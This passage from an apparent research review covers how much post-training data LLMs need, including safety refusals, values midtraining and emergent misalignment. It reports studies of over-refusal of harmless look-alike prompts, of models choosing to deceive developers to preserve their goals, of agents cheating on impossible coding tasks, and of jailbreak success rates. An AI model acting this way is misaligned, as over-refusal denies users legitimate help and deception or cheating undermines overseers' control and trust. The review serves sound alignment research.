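| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD 2) | 39.4 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 69.8 |
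| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 12.0 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 71.2 |

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples made up for a 200-fold difference in model size when the prompt contained the answer. It did not help with trivia questions, which the model had to answer from memory. GPT-3 might also have improved with fine-tuning, so the table may overstate the effect of the examples alone.

These tests differ in more than whether the prompt contains the answer, so the team also tested the same questions in two formats. When the prompt listed possible answers, going from 32 to 2,048 examples raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 64.2 to 75.4 and the 77-million-parameter model's from 14.5 to 52.5. Without the list, the larger model's score rose only from 14.7 to 17.5 and the smaller model's from 1.0 to 4.0. The researchers traced these small gains to test answers that also appeared in the training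 data.

These results suggest that a model can learn a strategy from a few hundred examples and apply it to new questions. If it is asked for the capital of Micronesia and given four cities, it can rule out Rome and Tokyo without knowing the answer, but it can't learn from the other examples that the capital is Palikir. *LIMA* cites this study when it argues that a small set of examples should be enough, and the study supports that for tasks where the model has the information it needs. The study also shows that the smallest model can gain the most from more examples: it gained 38 points with the list, while the largest gained 11.

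### More tasks for larger models

Google's Flan project increased the variety of tasks instead of the number of examples per task. In 2022 Hyung Won Chung and colleagues assembled 1,836 tasks, most of them existing language datasets rewritten as instructions. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), training on them raised the average score of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, by 9.4%.

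In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) measured how the benefit depends on the number of tasks and the size of the model. They trained T5 models of five sizes on random selections of 8 to 1,836 tasks. Every selection included the same eight test tasks, and they used MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, to measure performance on tasks outside the collection.

Performance on the eight familiar tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined. Larger models peaked later and declined less, presumably because they can learn more tasks without interference. Dong and colleagues' 7B model had a similar problem when trained on mathematics, coding and chat together. On MMLU, scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training tasks, and only the smallest T5 model peaked before reaching all 1,836 tasks.

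Longpre and colleagues warn against expecting the same returns from every additional thousand tasks, because adding more from one source can eventually stop helping. They also added reversed versions of some tasks, in which the model might have to write the question that fits an answer. Leaving these out lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 50.3 to 41.7. With the complete recipe, that model slightly outscored the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML, which was trained on a different collection of about 2,000 tasks and scored 49.1. The two had different base models, so the data can't explain the whole difference, but size was clearly a poor guide to performance after instruction tuning.

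### Llama 4's discarded demonstrations

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) suggests that the largest models may need far fewer demonstrations. Meta removed 95% of the SFT data for Llama 4 Behemoth, compared with about 50% for its smaller models. Behemoth, which was still in training, has nearly 2 trillion parameters, with 288 billion active per token. If the original pools were the same size, Behemoth trained on about a tenth as many demonstrations, but Meta doesn't give their sizes.

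For Maverick, one of the smaller models, Meta had Llama models label the demonstrations by difficulty and removed more than half as too easy. A model learns little from a response it already predicts well, and a larger model will predict more responses well. The same pool could therefore contain fewer useful examples for the larger Behemoth than for Maverick. This would explain why Meta didn't need the discarded examples, but not why keeping them would do harm.

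Meta attributes the harm to SFT and DPO, which it found can restrict the range of responses a model produces during the reinforcement learning that follows. Reinforcement learning can reward a good solution only if the model produces it, so a model that has learned to imitate one way of answering may never produce a better one. Meta reports that this lowered accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics, and that light SFT followed by large-scale reinforcement learning worked better.

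Much of Behemoth's training moved to reinforcement learning, which had its own prompts, so the 95% cut doesn't show how much data the model needed to become an assistant. Meta published no scores for Behemoth with the full set, or for a smaller model with 95% removed, so the effect of size remains uncertain. NVIDIA also seems to have used less SFT for its largest Nemotron 3 model than for its smallest. But the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on more than two million demonstrations before reinforcement learning, so heavy pruning is evidently not required for reinforcement learning to work.

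### Preference data and reinforcement learning

Researchers have no joint law of this kind for preference data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference-training methods, lists the effects of model size and data size among the field's open problems. For the newest law on the number of comparisons, Aouad and colleagues varied the reward model's size but took all responses from one 4-billion-parameter assistant.

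Most of the evidence suggests that larger assistants gain less from the same preference signal. Hou and colleagues saw this with both a 32B and a 200B reward model, so having too small a reward model for the assistant probably doesn't fully explain it. Tülu 3's preference training also improved its largest model less than its smallest, as Geng and colleagues' analysis of preference pairs would predict.

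Small models can also lose more from preference training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews early experiments in which RLHF lowered benchmark scores for models below about 10 billion parameters but raised them for models with 13 and 52 billion. Even if preference training improves a larger model's preferred behavior less, it can therefore have a better effect on the model's other abilities.

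Canale also measured how much corrective training models of different sizes need to reach a fixed target. The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with LoRA and tested them on questions with two possible answers. The compute needed to correct the models' stated risky dispositions grew as N^0.48, where N is the number of parameters. Each example takes compute roughly in proportion to N, so the number of examples needed must have fallen as about N^(−0.52). By this fit, the 72B model needed about a thirteenth as many examples as the 0.5B model.

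For false answers, the compute hardly changed with model size (N^(−0.05)), which implies that the number of examples fell even more steeply. Much of this fall comes from larger models giving fewer false answers to begin with, and their advantage shrank considerably when Canale set the target relative to each model's starting error. For both problems, the compute grew faster between the largest models, so further increases in size may save few examples. The result for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was too uncertain to classify.

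Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives larger models an advantage in learning speed as well. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models over the same range of sizes on about 50,000 mathematics problems. The share of test problems a model got wrong fell in proportion to D^(−k), where D is the number of training problems and k depends on the number of parameters N:

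k = K_max / (1 + N_0/N).

K_max is the maximum rate of learning, and N_0 is the model size at which the rate is half of K_max. A model four times as large as N_0 learns at 80% of the maximum rate, and doubling its size raises this only to 89%. In the experiments, the benefit of size shrank noticeably above 32 billion parameters. The same formula also fitted Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

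In Zhang and colleagues' law, by contrast, the data exponent is the same for every model. Zhang and colleagues measured the loss on given translations and summaries, while Tan and colleagues counted wrong answers. D also means different things in the two studies. Tan and colleagues followed each model through a single training run with the problems sorted from easy to hard, so a larger D meant more training and harder problems as well as more data. They could reuse a smaller set of problems up to 25 times without a significant loss of accuracy, though reusing it 100 times led to overfitting. Their curves therefore mostly show that larger models learn more from each training step, and are weaker evidence of how many distinct problems those models need.

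The gains were also mostly in mathematics. Scores on coding and science questions barely rose, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

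## How much data refusals and values need

Most of the curves so far track helpfulness or skill. Developers also train assistants to refuse dangerous requests, to be honest and to act on certain values, but far fewer experiments vary the amount of data for these goals. A little data has some effect, since LIMA learned to refuse many harmful requests from 13 examples. Some safe behavior also comes from other sources, since Tülu 3's 8B model still scored 74.7 on safety without dedicated safety data. Any experiment on refusals also needs to measure whether the model is still useful, because a model can be safe simply by refusing everything.

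### Adding safety data to Llama 2

Meta's Llama 2 team held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. They trained a separate model on each mixture and scored its responses with their own safety and helpfulness reward models. The average safety score rose substantially as they added safety data, and the very unsafe responses gradually disappeared. These responses matter more than the average score because most safety failures come from a small number of unusual prompts. Average helpfulness stayed constant, which the team attributes to the large amount of helpfulness data.

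False refusals did increase on ordinary helpfulness prompts, from one to eight (0.006% to 0.05%), but that is far too few to noticeably change an average. The team also wrote 210 prompts that look dangerous but are harmless, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. On these, the false refusal rate rose from 15% to 27%.

Two of the team's examples show how differently individual prompts can respond. In one, a user asks for jokes for a comedy roast. In the other, the model has to play a woman who thinks pineapple on pizza is "an abomination" and answer an invitation to get a slice. The reward models scored the responses from 0 to 1:

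| Safety data used | Roast: safety | Roast: helpfulness | Pizza: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

On the roast, the model began to object to the request and offer milder jokes between 10% and 25% of the data. On the pizza prompt, it played along until the last step, then turned down the invitation and objected to the word "abomination". The team picked these prompts as illustrations, so they don't show how common such changes are. But a smooth average curve can evidently hide sudden changes on single prompts, which happen at different amounts of data.

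Some of the rise in the average safety score may also reflect a more cautious tone. When trained on all the safety data, the model mistook the name of a dessert for a sexual request and lectured the user, and the reward model gave that response 0.92 for safety.

After only a few thousand safety demonstrations, the model wrote as well as the annotators, so the team switched to preference training, as it had for helpfulness.

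### A few hundred examples and their side effects

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested much smaller amounts. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture. In the demonstrations, GPT-3.5 responded to harmful requests, mostly by refusing. Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, even with 2,000.

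The model trained on 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few such prompts. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) notes that it had none, and that training on harmful requests and harmless look-alikes together can improve safety while limiting false refusals. The rise in false refusals may therefore come more from one-sided data than from the amount of data.

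When Bianchi and colleagues phrased the harmful requests in their safety examples as questions ("How do I…?"), the trained models complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…"). Even the model trained without safety data usually disagreed with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it would still write an argument for that claim on request. The safety examples taught it to act on the view it could already express.

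Five hundred examples had a large effect here, while Llama 2 seems to have needed over 10,000 to change its answer to the roast prompt. The amounts are much closer as shares of the training data, since 500 examples make up 2.4% of the smaller training set and Llama 2's answer changed somewhere between 1.1% and 2.7%. One prompt is weak evidence, but it suggests that the share of safety data may matter more than the number of examples when a model trains on all its data together.

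Bianchi-style data did less well against attacks on newer models. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* tested only direct requests, not prompts designed to get around a model's training. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024), which used Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded 70% of the time after training with 100 safe examples and 60% with 1,000. The percentages are consistent with a test of only about 46 prompts, so the drop from 70% to 60% is uncertain. Training on 1,000 unsafe examples with a different loss lowered the rate to 20%.

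The number of safety examples needed can also depend heavily on how they are selected. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on 40,000 safety examples, which lowered the success rate of attacks from 19–38% to 1–2.5%. The paper's own selection method got comparable results with 700 of those examples, while selection by a language-model judge needed 5,616 and selection by rules needed 21,566.

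### Ten examples on a reasoning model

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, went down to ten examples. They fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model, on three safety datasets of about a thousand demonstrations each, and then on only ten from each. The table shows how often the model responded safely on three tests of harmful requests and attacks, and how often it avoided refusing harmless look-alikes:

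| Safety dataset | Examples | Safe responses | Look-alikes not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 100.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 51.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 43.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 81.2% |

Ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, but not to teach it to answer harmless look-alikes. Training on R1-ACT's full set worked far better on look-alikes because its demonstrations first assess whether a request is harmful, and some conclude that it isn't. The ten-example sample contained only harmful requests. Another 949 examples added 10 points on harmful requests and 37 on look-alikes, so a developer who measured only safety would see much less reason to collect them.

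Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training activates knowledge the model already has. This is plausible, but that knowledge may not have come from pretraining. The model was built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant that scored 82.8% on the same safety tests. Fine-tuning on reasoning had apparently weakened the effects of its earlier safety training, and the ten examples may have restored them. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how many examples a base model would need.

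More safety data also damaged the model's reasoning. As the team increased the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy in mathematics fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they had the model rewrite the 600 examples in its own words before training, accuracy was 66.4%. A companion run with 600 unmodified examples scored 29.0%, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gain from rewriting is large either way. Much of the damage evidently came from imitating another model's short, formulaic refusals.

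### Shaping values before post-training

Refusing a request is a fairly simple behavior. Honesty and respect for human oversight are harder to demonstrate in every situation where they might matter, so some researchers try to establish such values before post-training begins. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only what the text contained about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the data. In one model's documents, AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations, and in the other's they behave badly.

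They tested the models on questions that offer an AI assistant one acceptable and one misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
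| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million SFT conversations, including 150,000 on safety, and 270,000 preference pairs, including 26,000 on safety. When then prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with added stories of aligned AI chose it 9% of the time. The gap was 36 points before post-training and 25 after, so about 70% of it remained. This figure is rough because the base models had answered with a different prompt.

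The result shows that two million examples don't necessarily erase what a model learned earlier. The post-training safety examples mostly covered misuse, such as dangerous or toxic requests, while the questions were about deception and power-seeking, so the result doesn't show that post-training is weak at teaching these values. The model trained on text about misaligned AI even ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. Similarly, the Llama 2 team had reported that models with less heavily filtered pretraining data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe.

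The intervention before post-training was also large, adding 5.5 billion tokens of documents, more than the roughly 4 billion tokens in the two SFT passes. But most of those documents may have been unnecessary. With only 500 million tokens of the same kind, added at the end of base-model training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the full amount.

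OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested whether such effects survive more demanding training. The researchers trained copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 of the same documents, about 340 million tokens. One copy's documents depicted aligned AI, another's depicted misaligned AI, and a third copy skipped this stage, called midtraining. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without safety training.

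The differences depended on how closely the test resembled the documents. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In seven chat tests, the aligned and misaligned copies mostly scored about the same, and in one the misaligned copy did better. In tests where the model worked as an agent and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI notes that other kinds of documents, or more documents, might work better.

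Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much conflicting data it takes to override such training. They invented a shipping business in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trade runs, either by a charter of fairness rules or by the lowest price. They trained a 110-billion-parameter base model on 190 million tokens about the charter, gave it ordinary instruction tuning, and then fine-tuned it on 8,192 dispatching examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the lower price over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

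In conversation, both versions could still describe the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so asking a model about its values would not have revealed the change.

The midtraining may be less fragile than the 2% figure suggests. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so the 164 were the only fine-tuning examples that favored one over the other. Still, real training data may well contain a few examples that reward the wrong motive, as few as were enough here.

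The documents' effect also carried over only partly to rules without demonstrations. When the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's clauses, midtraining raised the model's success on the other two from 19% to 53%. The study mostly used one run per condition and an artificial task. Baines and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic in which documents about the principles for its Claude models improved behavior on unfamiliar agent tests, and the effects could persist through reinforcement learning. The evidence on persistence is therefore mixed, and persistence seems to depend on both the type of document and the later training.

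### Narrow data with broad effects

A small dataset can also make an assistant worse well beyond the dataset's subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws made it give malicious responses to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither secure code nor insecure code that the prompts presented as educational caused the effect. The apparent intent behind the answers seems to matter, not just the flawed code.

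Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also caused it. They kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. But an internal feature that they linked to toxic characters became more active at 5%, when the model still passed every test of its behavior. The amount of bad data that seems harmless therefore depends on whether researchers measure the model's behavior or its internal features.

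The number of bad examples is a crude measure of their effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traced the effect to individual training examples and found that some contribute much more than others, and that the most influential ones differ between models.

Reversing the misalignment took even less data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned responses to 0.1%. The same number of examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but even after longer training, that model wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had suppressed the broad misalignment more effectively than it suppressed the insecure coding.

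Such quick recoveries may partly depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), about 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to realign a 14B Qwen model, which then resisted further bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the team matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They tested one model on eight questions, so this doesn't overturn the OpenAI result, but it is a good reason to check answer length before concluding that a few examples changed a model's values.

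Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious character, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, along with the rest of its behavior. In support of this, they found that amplifying the toxic-character feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and that suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

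Both sides of the dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis can cite these results. If ten examples produce refusals, the model presumably already had the ability to refuse, as the hypothesis predicts. But if a few thousand coding answers can make a model behave maliciously in general, fine-tuning changes much more than style and format.

The number of examples doesn't show how deep a change is, because it reflects how much information the model needs to identify a behavior, not how important the behavior is. Suppose a base model can play 1,000 equally likely characters, and each training example rules out half of those that remain. Ten examples leave about one character, whether the characters differ only in tone or in whether they would sabotage human oversight. A change that needs a lot of data isn't necessarily deep, either. Llama 2 may have needed thousands of safety examples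 mainly because it was learning from 900,000 others at the same time.

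## What the scaling curves show about the depth of alignment

Both sides in the dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis infer the depth of alignment from the amount of training data. Defenders reason that a thousand examples can make a good assistant and that a model can't learn much from so few, so alignment must add little to what the model learned in pretraining. Critics point out that scores keep rising as the data grows to a million examples or more, and conclude that the model must still be learning a great deal and that alignment must be deep.

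Each argument infers how much a model learned from the number of examples, then infers depth from how much it learned, and either inference can be wrong. "Depth" can also mean how much information post-training adds, which parts of the network it changes, how far the change carries over to new situations, or how hard the change is to undo. A change can be small by one of these measures and large by another.

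### From the number of examples to the amount learned

A curve can level off because the test is too easy, the judge rewards style, or the examples are ambiguous. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, showed nine language models up to 40 choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always pick an AI agent that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that is fair and speaks informally. The test then swapped the styles, so a model had to predict whether the user would follow the value or the style. The models predicted the value only 30% of the time, and this rate hardly changed with more examples. Extra examples could hardly help, because value and style explained each one equally well. The examples were in the prompt, but ambiguous training data would pose the same problem.

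A few examples can also change a model's behavior greatly without teaching it much. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examined why 6,000 examples of insecure code can make a model broadly malicious. It found that four unrelated kinds of bad data all acted on the same small set of directions in the model's internal activity, which existed before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This supports the explanation by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI that such data strengthens a character the model already had, so the model may have learned little from the examples.

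A rising scaling curve may track a skill but miss a change in values. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) followed models through fine-tuning that made them misaligned and found that they mastered the target task first. With GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. The task score would therefore have been almost no guide to changes in the model's values. Values can also have their own scaling curve. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a Gemma model did not improve until it had trained on about 2 million tokens describing a risk-averse character.

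A higher score does not always mean new knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B direct questions about 100 recent news events before giving it any information about them. The base model answered 8% correctly, and a version trained on older multi-step questions answered 32%. The training had contained nothing about the events, so it must have improved the model's use of what it already had, even if only by improving its guesses.

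### Task complexity

Counting examples gives a repetitive example the same weight as a surprising one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count bits instead. They define a task as a distribution of inputs with a scoring rule, such as school mathematics problems scored by whether the final answer is right. The task's complexity at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches that score:

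C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A second quantity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program when the program can use a model's weights θ without counting them toward its length. Without a model, a program that solves 90% of school problems would have to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a calculation. With a model, it may only need to contain instructions for the model. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

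Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers wrote working programs and measured those. Each is a Python script with one of three kinds of content:

| Content | What the program does | How they count its length |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | fine-tunes the model on them, then answers | compressed size of the examples |
| Adapter weights | adds them to the model, then answers | 16 bits per weight, or fewer if the adapter learns to use less precision |
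| A prompt | places it before each question | compressed size of the prompt |

The program's length also includes the script, but not standard software libraries. The model is used to compress the examples, so a token to which it assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is the token's SFT loss measured in bits. An example to which the model already assigns high probability therefore adds little to the program's length. The length also excludes the work of finding the program, so an adapter trained on hundreds of thousands of examples adds only the size of its weights.

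The team tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B at the end of the main pretraining stage. Without adaptation, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and most of those bits were the script. For English–French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. The best scores on IFEval took a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. By comparison, Olmo 3 7B's pretraining text came to about 24 terabytes.

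Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among the medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. URIAL's prompt and LIMA's thousand demonstrations are both ways of finding a short program, and each works best at a different length, so they are not separate arguments for the hypothesis.

With this framework, the team can also answer Raghavendra and colleagues, who had taken steadily rising accuracy as evidence against the hypothesis. The definition includes a target score because a task can need very little information for a good score and a great deal for the best one. For example, a program of 1.2 million bits brought Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, six points higher than a program with about 1/275 as many bits. Even the largest programs scored only slightly higher, and the team suspects that reaching the maximum would take far more information.

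The reply shows that a rising curve doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it defends a weaker claim than LIMA's. LIMA claimed that models learn their capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining, while the reply claims only that many tasks have short programs that achieve a high score. Almost any curve is compatible with this weaker claim because the team sets no limit on "short" or "high". The team acknowledges that it found no principled way to set one.

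Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. The best GSM8K score they could get from Olmo 3 7B was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining, but the second score took a program of 5 million bits. With the post-trained model, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. They conclude that pretraining makes a high score possible and that post-training makes it easy to reach. Part of the drop in program length may simply come from practice material for GSM8K and IFEval, which was in both families' post-training data. The program's length also doesn't account for post-training itself, which used about 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3 and put into the weights some of the information that the base model needed from a program.

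All the lengths are upper bounds, and some are probably very loose. Before post-training, SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of 50 billion bits, the size of all its fine-tuned weights. The compressed training set takes about 30 million bits, so a program that contained the data and repeated the same training exactly would be over a thousand times shorter. The team also has no good estimate of how long a program would have to be without any model, so they can't calculate how much information a model holds about a task. And they measured one task at a time, while an assistant has to handle thousands.

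### Lambert's elicitation view

Lambert agrees that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, but he rejects the word "superficial". He set out this view in early 2025 in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay on the website Interconnects. He compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which teams start with a new chassis and engine and then improve the aerodynamics all year. The best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. His group raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open assistant, from 35 to 48 without changing most of its pretraining.

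Lambert's main evidence compares two ways of teaching a model mathematics. OpenMathInstruct 2 showed gains from SFT on up to 14.3 million examples, which looks like a model slowly acquiring a skill. But reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can reach much higher scores. Since reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model already produces, he infers that much of the ability was there before training and that SFT was an inefficient way to draw it out.

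Scale still matters in this account because a larger base model has more to draw out and can absorb more varied changes, and more post-training data can draw out more of what the model has. Lambert thinks LIMA showed only that a few examples can substantially change a model's results on chat tests, which are often a poor guide to harder abilities. He points out that base models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics learn to write long chains of reasoning and then improve on many other reasoning tests. Long reasoning is a kind of style that clearly affects what the model can do.

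The comparison is less lopsided than it sounds, because a few thousand problems can produce a very large number of attempts in reinforcement learning. The elicitation view is also hard to test. Lambert admits that it is difficult to know when a skill is entirely new, and he thinks it is often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data. Under that assumption, almost any gain counts as elicitation. It is even harder to tell whether a skill is new with base models such as Nemotron 3 Nano's, whose pretraining data included millions of model-written answers.

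### What a new output layer can and cannot do

Another approach is to restrict which parts of the model training can change. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze all of Llama 2 except its final layer. That layer turns the network's last internal state into a score for each possible next token. They trained it to imitate the probabilities of Meta's tuned chat model, and they call whatever it can learn superficial, because the layer can change the choice of words but not how the model processes the text.

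| Llama 2 version | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B | Harmful responses, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% | 66% |
| Base model, LIMA's data | 5.8% | 11.4% | 42% | 51% | 84% |
| Base model, new output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% | 0% |
| Meta's chat model | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% | 0% |

The new layer reproduced all of the chat model's safety on these direct requests, but only 53% of its gain in mathematics at 7B and 62% at 13B. In one of the team's examples, the base model with the new layer was asked for the total cost of some pastries. It set out the steps as the chat model did and got each subtotal right, but then made an arithmetic error, adding $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

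The layer also matched the chat model's probabilities almost perfectly over the first ten or so tokens of a response, where the base and chat models differ most, but it did less well on later tokens. This agrees with the token comparison by Lin and colleagues, in which most changes were stylistic and came early. It also shows that the remaining differences are harder to reproduce.

Training on LIMA's thousand examples made the 7B model more harmful than the base model, so a thousand examples can also achieve much less than a shallow change to the output layer. The comparison somewhat favors the output layer, because Chen and colleagues trained it on questions from the same four benchmarks they used for testing.

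Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to define superficial knowledge as only what a linear layer can express. In their own tests, the method gave neither short programs nor high scores. The output layer of Llama 2 7B contains about 131 million numbers, so a change to it is large by their measure even though it affects only the last step.

### Small changes inside the network

In the opposite case, a tiny change acts throughout the model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, changing only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. These numbers control a fixed set of random adjustments spread across the network's layers. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, and to 95% with 120 numbers.

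SFT on the same problems reached only 83% with 13 trained parameters and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning. The team attributes this to SFT making the model learn every detail of a demonstration, including many that don't matter for solving the problem. A reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit indicates whether the answer was right. The size of the update needed therefore depends partly on the training method, and a curve from SFT alone may exaggerate how much a model needs to learn.

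The starting model had already been through post-training, and the researchers note that the pretraining data for Qwen models may have included similar problems. In their results on a wider set of tests, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, which would leave a gain of under four points. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. Training only 13 parameters raised the average over six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 when all 7.6 billion parameters were trained.

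In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) combined parts of base and tuned models to find where post-training acts. He asked models whether negated statements about geography were true, and he also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but some base models' own answers did not. He measured how well the answers separated them with a sensitivity score that is 0 at chance, negative when the answers are systematically reversed, and 4.54 at its maximum. The base model of Apertus, an open 8-billion-parameter model, scored −0.88, and the model scored 4.54 after SFT.

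SFT evidently taught the model no new geography, which supports the hypothesis. But the change it made was deeper than the output layer. When Laubrock replaced the first 8 layers of the tuned Apertus model with those of the base model, the improvement remained, but it disappeared when he replaced the first 16. In OLMo 2 7B, SFT also changed how the model represented the negated statement. Copying the tuned model's hidden states for the statement's tokens into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement.

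He then added 2,000 labeled examples to a small SFT set for OLMo 2, each asking whether a news text was written by a person or an AI. Sensitivity on German newspaper texts rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 without these examples. On short chat messages it fell from 0.04 to −0.58, which is worse than chance, because signs of AI authorship in news are misleading in chat. The probes detected authorship about as well as before, so 2,000 examples were enough to teach the model which of its existing information to use. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and larger ones might misread such questions less often.

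### Measurements that would tell a thin layer from a deep one

Behavior on ordinary prompts is a weak test of depth, because a model can play a role convincingly without much else changing. *Open Character Training* (2025) therefore trained models to have particular traits and then told them to drop the role. The trained traits persisted more often than prompted traits, which were often replaced by the style of a generic assistant.

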